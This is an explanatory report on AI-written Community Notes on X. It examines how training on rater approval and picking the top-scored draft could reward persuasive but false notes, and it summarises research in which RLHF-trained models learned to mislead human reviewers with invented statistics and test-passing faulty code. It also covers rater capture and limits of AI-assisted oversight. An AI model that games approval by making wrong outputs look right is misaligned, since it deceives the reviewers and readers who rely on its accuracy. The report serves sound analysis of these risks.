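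When X announced its plan, Damian Collins, a former UK technology minister, accused the company of "leaving it to bots to edit the news" and feared that it would promote lies and conspiracy theories, according to Booth's (2025) Guardian article, *Experts warn X's AI fact-checkers could fuel misinformation*. Inside Telecom's *AI Tests Human Fact-Checkers on X. Who Will Win?* also reported his warning about "industrial manipulation" of what people see and trust. In the same article, Andy Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, worried that AI might end up drafting, reviewing and publishing notes without careful human thought.

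X said people would keep the final say. Bloomberg Law's *X Will Deploy AI to Write Community Notes, Expand Fact-Checking* (2025) reported that X had promised humans would still review the AI notes. Indicator thought X insisted on this so strongly that it raised doubts.

X has kept its promise that only humans rate notes, so the fully automated system that Dudfield described hasn't come about. But human raters don't remove the worry about persuasion, because they are the people a persuasive note would convince. Requiring agreement between opposing camps stops a false note only if at least one camp isn't convinced by it. *The Repost #05* (2025), a newsletter from RMIT, an Australian university, quoted a fact-checker who objected that the shape of the Earth doesn't depend on whether social media users can agree about it.

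### How selection could favour false notes

Helpfulness hacking can arise whenever a process keeps choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Economists and computer scientists know this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines start optimising for it.

Ratings are an imperfect measure of accuracy because raters also respond to tone and familiar publishers. When people write notes, these qualities may go together, since someone careful enough to find a good source is probably also careful about wording. A language model can word a note carefully whether or not the research behind it is good, so careful wording is now weaker evidence that a note is accurate.

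Choosing among drafts can make this worse or better. The Community Writer picks from up to three drafts by each of its models, using their ClaimOpinion scores. Suppose each draft independently has a 10% chance of containing a false claim:

- If the score has nothing to do with truth, 10% of the chosen drafts are false.
- If a false draft always outscores a true one, 27% are false, because that is the chance that at least one of the three is.
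- If a true draft always outscores a false one, only 0.1% are false, because all three would have to be.

The real figure must lie between these extremes. False drafts might score higher if ignoring an awkward detail makes the correction cleaner, or lower if models write more vaguely when unsure. Three drafts from one model will also tend to share mistakes, which weakens the effect in both directions.

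Training on past approval can also lead a model to write persuasive but false notes. If raters approve a false note, a model trained on Helpful notes will learn to imitate it. X doesn't say whether it removes inaccurate notes from CN Grok's training data, and approval alone wouldn't show which notes are inaccurate.

Finally, the writer deletes notes that fail and avoids similar ones. This is useful, but it removes only the errors that raters can see.

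### What this could do to the notes people see

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AI writer submits 1,000 drafts, 100 of them false. At first, raters approve 12% of the true drafts and 4% of the false ones. Then the writer becomes more persuasive, and raters approve false drafts as often as true ones.

| | At first | After the writer becomes more persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| True notes shown | 108 of 900 | 108 of 900 |
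| False notes shown | 4 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| All notes shown | 112 | 120 |
| Share of shown notes that are false | 3.6% | 10% |
| Overall approval rate | 11.2% | 12.0% |

The share of false notes almost triples, and the raters no longer improve on the drafts, 10% of which were false. Yet the approval rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 notes. Anyone who noticed the increase would probably take it for good news, and X's quota would reward it as long as Not Helpful verdicts didn't also increase.

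The share of shown notes that are false depends on how the AI writer responds to rejection. Suppose half of the false drafts contain obvious errors, which raters approve 1% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which they approve 7% of the time, for the 4% average in the table. If the writer learns to discard the drafts with obvious errors, the share of shown notes that are false falls to 3.1%. If it learns to rewrite them so that their errors become subtle, the share rises to 6.1%. A rejection is a sign that something was wrong with a note, but either response will make rejections less frequent.

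### Models that learned to convince reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) produced this effect without deliberately training for it. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Li and colleagues proposed to adapt for Community Notes. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. People judged work that the models produced before and after training, without knowing which version they were seeing.

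The 35 reviewers of the reading answers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. The ten programming students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. All of them earned more for correct judgments. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could count how often reviewers accepted wrong ones:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
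|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The reviewers were still making an effort, as they used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs by the trained model than on those by the untrained one.

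The models had become better at making wrong answers look right. The reading model invented more believable statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support its answer, and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote faulty programs that still passed the three to five tests a typical reviewer tried. Its code was also harder to read, so reviewers had to rely on those tests.

When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The result is also the best argument for testing an AI writer's accuracy separately.

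This experiment resembles Community Notes more closely than other research on persuasion, because people with limited time judged the work of a model trained on human approval. The reviewers were still misled when they had the source in front of them, and a rater who skims a long report for a minute or two is in a similar position.

A single reviewer decided each of these cases, whereas a note needs about ten ratings from people with differing views. A crowd gives strong protection as long as each member usually catches the error, but that protection can disappear quickly if individual raters become easier to fool. Suppose a note needs approval from at least eight of ten raters, whose mistakes are independent. If each has a 41% chance of accepting a false note, as in the first row of the table, the note passes 1.5% of the time. If the chance rises to 65%, it passes 26% of the time.

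The absolute figures don't transfer to X because the models had only about seven billion parameters and the researchers measured acceptance only on questions the models got wrong. Today's AI writers can search the web and should produce fewer false drafts, but that doesn't make the remaining ones any easier for raters to catch.

### What persuasive conversations show

Two larger studies tested whether AI could change people's political opinions by talking to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues for an average of nine minutes with language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared people's opinions before and after, then used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims the persuading models made. The checking model's accuracy scores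 agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

One experiment chose replies in much the same way that the Community Writer chooses drafts. The researchers trained a reward model on past conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the system generated 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. On open-source models, this method shifted opinions by 2.32 percentage points more and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

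When the researchers instead trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive past conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion hardly changed. So imitating Helpful notes could be fairly safe, while repeatedly picking the draft with the best predicted rating carries more risk. The Community Writer picks drafts this way, and X hasn't explained CN Grok's training well enough to show whether it also imitates Helpful notes.

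The reward model had less effect on commercial models, making them only 0.63 points more persuasive on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this was because these models' replies were too similar to offer much choice. If Grok's drafts are also very similar, picking the best of three won't change its notes much either.

The study also helps explain why persuasive models were less accurate. They changed minds mainly by making many factual claims, and the more they made, the more they got wrong. Telling the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on information made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because when the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

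Community Notes are short, and the AI notes in Li and Bakker's field test averaged 36 words. The shortest format in the persuasion study was a single 200-word message, which changed opinions by about 7 points. Conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more effective. A single message can therefore be persuasive, but the study didn't test one as short as two sentences.

The later study shows how much length matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes, but AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. After eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

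The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that an AI writer wouldn't have the same advantage in a short note.

Short AI messages can still be persuasive. The restricted AI matched some of the best debaters in the world and moved opinions about twice as far as ordinary members of the public did. Most people who write Community Notes aren't champion debaters. But the restricted AI had several turns to make its case and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while a note gets one attempt and usually makes one or two claims.

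In the study's most worrying result, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely associated with feeling well informed as true ones were. Raters should do better, since these participants weren't trying to check a note and the persuader didn't have to provide a source. But the result suggests that a rater who relies on whether a note feels trustworthy will learn very little about whether it is true.

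AI also persuaded more of the people who started out opposed to a policy. Of these participants, 48% supported the policy after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. This weakens the assumption that opponents will always resist persuasion. But people can reasonably change their minds about a policy without believing anything false. Approving a false note about an election is a different decision, especially for someone who already knows the other side's arguments.

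When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would matter for a campaign trying to win votes, but it gives Community Notes little protection, because a note only has to convince a rater long enough for them to press "helpful".

### What stands in the way

On political subjects, the raters who dislike a false note's conclusion are the strongest obstacle to its approval. They may also be the least impressed by AI writing, since Li and Bakker found that the preference for AI notes was weaker among people closer to either political extreme.

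A persuasive false note would probably succeed most often where there are no such raters, on a technical subject that few people understand and neither side disputes, such as how a battery works. X's quota already gives AI writers a reason to prefer uncontroversial subjects.

Raters can open a note's link and check whether the page supports the note, which people in the conversation studies couldn't necessarily do. If a note needs eight approvals out of ten, three raters who find the error can block the note. But they may miss it if a persuasive writer chooses a source in which the relevant passage seems to say what the note claims. Li and Bakker's writer had its largest estimated advantage with raters on text-only posts. The Community Writer's most direct check of sources, the Screenshot Rejector, doesn't cover those posts.

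The label marking a note as AI-written may make some raters more careful, but it probably isn't much of a safeguard by itself. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

Anyone with writing rights can also propose a rival note, which can give raters the missing evidence as well as a different conclusion. But somebody has to spot the problem first. Miller and colleagues take the absence of a human note as a sign that people were happy with the AI's version, but there would also be no human note if a false AI note had convinced them. If the original post was accurate, a rival note can only persuade raters to reject the false one, because X doesn't display notes that defend a post.

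Raters can still withdraw a note's Helpful status after it appears. Many more people then see the note, including some who know the subject, and new ratings can push its score back below the threshold. This makes a lasting error less likely than a brief one. However, readers may have seen the note thousands of times by then, and X normally locks the status after two weeks. The Community Writer's own deletion system wouldn't help, because it relies on poor early ratings and a persuasive note would have good ones.

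As a further defence, Li and colleagues proposed giving raters AI assistance. One model would attack a note by checking its sources and searching for contrary evidence, and another would defend it. Raters would then judge the argument instead of starting from scratch. AI safety researchers call this kind of help "scalable oversight". Li and colleagues recognised that the critic might share the mistakes of the AI that wrote the note, so it would make sense to use a critic from a different company. Miller and colleagues describe several automated critics that examine the Community Writer's drafts, but none that raters can consult.

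### Has it happened?

None of the three sources, CJR's review of AI accounts, Li and Bakker's field test, and Miller and colleagues' account of the Community Writer, describes a false AI note that won Helpful status by being persuasive. The false "No Kings" note that CJR described misled people without winning raters' approval.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Of these three sources, only CJR looked for errors, and its review appeared in November 2025, when AI wrote about a tenth of the notes shown.

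Finding a false note with Helpful status also wouldn't prove that persuasion earned it that status. Raters might have approved it because they already shared the misconception, or because the cited newspaper had made the mistake first. An investigator would need to show that the note's wording or choice of evidence convinced people who would otherwise have rejected the claim. X's public data includes raters' ratings and tags, but not what they believed before they read the note.

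## Can the pool of human raters be overloaded or captured?

A small group of committed raters can keep good notes off X, and one such group seems to have done so during the 2024 UK election. Getting a false note shown should be harder, because it needs support from raters on both sides. Overload makes capture easier, since a few votes count for more on a note that few others have rated.

### Are there enough ratings to go round?

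Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI writers might produce more notes than people could rate, or divide raters' attention so much that the most important notes got too little of it. A developer can double an AI writer's output by paying for more computing, but can't increase volunteers' time in the same way. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote notes on about 1,430 posts a day. R Street Institute assumes that each rating takes a minute and a half. At that rate, volunteers would need about 360 hours a day to give all those notes the ten ratings needed in practice for Helpful status.

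The 14,300 ratings a day in this calculation would be only about 6% of the daily volume that volunteers have already handled. The data behind *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* includes 45 million ratings from May to October 2024, or about 245,000 a day, though those were busy months before a US presidential election.

Ratings are spread very unevenly across notes. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* counts 184 million ratings and 2.2 million notes up to December 2025, an average of more than 80 ratings per note. Yet 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten. Miller and colleagues explain that contributors can write notes on posts few people see and can skip rating notes they don't find helpful. Notes with few ratings also date back to Birdwatch, so the 54% doesn't prove that AI writers have overloaded the raters. A fall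 in ratings per note since September 2025 would be better evidence, but Miller and colleagues don't report that trend.

Simulations suggest that X's algorithm fails to publish many good notes when ratings are sparse, whatever the cause. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong and colleagues ran the algorithm on simulated raters and notes whose true quality they knew. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication. When the researchers distributed ratings as unevenly as on X, it missed roughly 40% or more, even though every rater was honest. The two simulations also differed in how much the notes varied in quality, but the missing ratings probably explain most of the gap.

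Li and colleagues suggested using AI to steer raters towards the posts that matter most, and reusing approved notes on other posts that make the same claim. Reuse could save a lot of work. In the Los Angeles case that DiResta studied, raters faced 60 notes on 29 posts about one rumour. But reuse would copy any mistake to every matching post, and a bad match could put an accurate note under a post that never made the claim. Li and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of letting people vote against the match without voting against the note.

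### What counts as a good use of raters' time?

X responds to the overload problem by saying that the Community Writer needs relatively few ratings for each Helpful note. In June 2026, its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of Helpful notes. Other notes received nearly four times as many ratings for each one that became Helpful.

A larger share of its ratings also went to notes that became Helpful (29%, compared with 17% for top human writers), partly because it deletes failing notes early. Part of the gap may also come from the notifications X sends asking contributors to rate notes. These give priority to notes by top writers, which could bring extra ratings to their unsuccessful notes as well as their successful ones.

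These figures count a rating as useful only if the note becomes Helpful, so ratings that stop a false note don't count. Suppose a writer's notes receive 100 ratings. Thirty go to accurate notes that become Helpful, 15 to false notes that raters reject after reading the sources, and 55 to notes that stay undecided. The writer's efficiency is 30%, but it would have been 45% if the raters had approved the false notes without opening a link.

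Comparing the number of ratings used with the number of Helpful notes produced also favours quick agreement. A note rated Helpful after ten ratings looks more efficient than one that needs fifty because people disagree about its source, even if the disagreement was worth having. X is right to avoid wasting volunteers' time, but these measures can't distinguish careful checking from quick approval.

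Raters may already avoid the notes that need the most checking. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) examined about 2,250 posts from 18 months of notes on vaccines. They asked 382 people how plausible the claims were and how hard to check. Claims that seemed harder to check were significantly less likely to get a Helpful note. The researchers think raters are unwilling to make the effort. Harder claims might also attract weaker notes or more honest disagreement, though the researchers ran further analyses, including fact-checks by a language model, to help rule out other explanations.

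Raters have little reason to take on hard cases. Wack and colleagues point out that a rater can leave the work to thousands of others and gets no reward for rating difficult notes. Newcomers earn the right to write notes by helping to identify notes that later get a verdict, so they are more likely to benefit from rating an easy note than one likely to stay undecided. The Community Writer also chooses posts that are likely to get a Helpful note. Hard claims may therefore be passed over both when the AI writer selects posts and when people decide what to rate.

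### Who does most of the rating?

About 20% of raters have given 80% of all ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*. They average roughly 570 ratings each, compared with about 35 for everyone else. The imbalance grew in 2022 and has changed little since.

The most active raters also tend to return to notes on posts by the same authors. In a sample of 18 million ratings, the number of different authors per rater levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 if authors had been assigned at random. The most active tenth of raters were more sharply divided into two political camps than the rest, and leaned Republican overall.

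The study infers these leanings from whose posts people defend or help to correct. Someone who approved corrections only of Democrats' posts would therefore look strongly Republican, even if every correction was accurate. The results show that very active raters are selective, but not that they judge notes unfairly.

The researchers tested these raters' influence by deleting their ratings and running X's algorithm again. Without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes (3%) lost that status, and 7,768 notes were no longer rated Not Helpful. Without the top 10,000, the overlap between the old and new sets of Not Helpful notes fell to 69%. Those 10,000 are about 0.8% of all raters (the paper misprints this as 0.007%).

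Ten people out of 1.3 million clearly have a lot of influence. However, deleting anyone's ratings leaves notes with less evidence, which lowers their scores. The study doesn't report the effect of deleting the same number of ratings at random. A more favourable reading of the result is that these ten people helped thousands of notes reach the public.

### Can organised raters block notes or push them through?

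Truong and colleagues also simulated "bad raters" who voted against notes that deserved to appear. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no good notes. When the bad raters targeted only notes that favoured one side, it took about 20% of raters to block all of those notes, and notes favouring the other side were unaffected. Blocking 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

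X's filter for unreliable raters worked when there were few of them. Once there were enough, their ratings changed the first-round results, which left the filter without a reliable standard for identifying them.

Five per cent of X's raters would be about 65,000 accounts, which makes an attack on the whole programme difficult. Attacking a single note is easier, because only the people who rate that note count. Two hostile raters make up 17% of the total if ten honest people have rated the note, but only 4% if fifty have.

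The simulations are only a rough guide to X because they included the core model and one filter but not newer protections, such as the software that looks for raters who behave almost identically. Wack and colleagues say the estimate that the algorithm suppresses more than 40% of genuinely helpful notes comes from these simulations. The similar figure Bruns reported from Wack's conference talk therefore probably describes simulated notes rather than real ones.

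Blocking good notes also raises the share of bad notes among those shown. If X would normally show 60 good notes and 5 bad ones, about 8% are bad. If organised raters block all but one of the good notes, 5 of the 6 notes still shown are bad, even though the raters haven't promoted any bad notes.

The best-documented real case is much smaller than the simulated attacks. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on posts they wanted to protect, and two of them were active almost only during the election. Notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts disappeared at a higher rate than usual. Indicator couldn't establish who was behind the group, and found that the group's arguments were sometimes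 correct and its efforts sometimes failed.

Notes on a party leader's posts would probably face unusual opposition during an election anyway, so the five accounts may not have caused every disappearance. But the case shows that people will try to remove notes for political reasons, and that even a small group may have some effect.

Accusations have also come from the other side of politics. *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024), an article in the conservative US outlet The Federalist, alleged that Kamala Harris's presidential campaign wanted volunteers to block unwelcome notes. It quoted a user of the campaign's server on Discord, a chat service. The quoted message is evidence of what that user hoped to do, but not that any notes disappeared because of it.

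This evidence doesn't settle whether organised raters could get false notes shown. Truong's bad raters voted only against good notes, so they didn't test this. Requiring support from both sides protects least when a note has few honest ratings and perhaps nobody else has spotted the error.

### What if some raters aren't people?

Automated accounts posing as human raters would defeat the purpose of having people decide which notes are shown. If one operator controlled accounts on both sides of the political divide, their agreement would not show that people with opposing views found a note helpful. Accounts running on the same language model would also tend to make the same mistakes, even if nobody meant to manipulate the result.

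The damage would extend beyond the notes those accounts rated. AI writers learn from ratings, so a writer trained on machine ratings would learn to write notes that machines rate highly, while its developer believed it was learning from people.

The bot-like contributor that flagged cryptocurrency scams shows that automation has already entered the programme through ordinary accounts, but it is evidence only of automated writing. *Hijacking Community Notes*, by the security vendor ActiveFence, lists "inauthentic or automated accounts posing as legitimate contributors" among the tactics of coordinated campaigns. ActiveFence analysed 2,018 posts promoting a Russian-linked propaganda network and found that 156 had notes, but those counts don't measure how many raters were automated.

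A real person with a verified account can also ask a chatbot about every note and copy its answer. X could confirm that the account belongs to a human and still not know whether a human judged the notes.

### What defences are there, and what do they cost?

The phone check and six-month wait for new contributors are meant to prevent people from enrolling several times, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). They make false accounts harder to create, but a phone number doesn't prove that each account belongs to a different person. Li and colleagues suggest methods that would confirm this without revealing who the person is. A stricter check would probably put off some honest volunteers.

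X could also limit any one account's influence on the results. The study of very active raters suggests capping people's activity or giving less weight to the most active. But the top fifth of raters provide four-fifths of the ratings, so a strict cap would leave more notes without enough ratings.

Detecting coordinated accounts and removing only those avoids this drawback. Outsiders can help, because X publishes its code and ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reproduced the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.8% of notes, so a researcher can calculate fairly reliably what status notes would have had without a suspicious group's ratings. But sincere supporters of one party may vote alike without ever having met, which can look like coordination. Steve Nowottny, editor of Full Fact, told Indicator that partisan opposition, "whether coordinated or not",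 may hide useful notes.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* proposes a scoring model that weights raters by "quality sensitivity" instead of counting them all equally. Quality sensitivity measures how closely a person's ratings follow the notes' scores, after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. The median rater would keep about the same influence as now, while the bottom 1% would have less than half their current influence.

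For example, suppose ten people rate a note. Once leniency and viewpoint are removed, eight approve of it by 0.5 and two disapprove by 0.4. Ignoring penalties, the present model gives the note the average, 0.32. If the two critics have a sensitivity of 0.48 and the others have 1, the proposed model gives it 0.43, which is above the usual threshold for Helpful status.

The new model could ease overload as well as manipulation. On real notes, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the present model's accuracy. But the researchers measured accuracy by comparing each model with its own later estimates, so a model whose estimates quickly stabilized at a wrong value would also score well. They therefore ran simulations in which they knew the notes' true quality. With half the raters behaving badly, the new model's error was 0.204 and the present model's was 0.324. With no bad raters, the two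 models' errors were almost equal.

The new model only partly protected notes against organised groups. When the researchers added coordinated negative ratings to real data, it reduced the effect on targeted notes by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the attack. They also acknowledge that the model gives people a reason to manipulate raters' weights.

The system might also penalise people for being right when most others are wrong. In the example, the two critics might be specialists who had found a real error, and reducing their influence would expose the public to that error. The researchers reply that such people would gain influence once later ratings proved them right, but that depends on other raters noticing the error before X locks the note's status.

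### Could AI help raters check notes?

An AI assistant could make careful rating less work by opening a note's sources, finding the relevant passage and looking for opposing evidence. The debate between two models that Li and colleagues proposed would also give raters specific objections to judge. This might help most with the difficult claims that raters now seem to avoid.

If Grok writes a note, another version of Grok criticises it and a rater accepts the criticism without looking further, a mistake that both versions share can pass every stage. Debate is meant to expose such errors, but if both models have misunderstood a source in the same way, neither may point out the misunderstanding.

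Even a good assistant could make the crowd less reliable. In the earlier example, ten independent raters, each with a 41% chance of accepting a false note, let it through only 1.5% of the time. If all ten instead follow one AI critic that misses only 10% of false notes, a false note passes 10% of the time. The critic is much more accurate than any single rater, but when it misses a false note, all ten raters make the same mistake.

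An assistant that tells raters a note is accurate encourages them to copy its verdict, and the ratings then measure the assistant's judgment more than theirs. If the assistant instead shows the note's claim beside the exact passage in its source, raters can check the claim themselves in a few seconds. The assistant could still choose a misleading passage, so raters would need an easy way to open the whole document.
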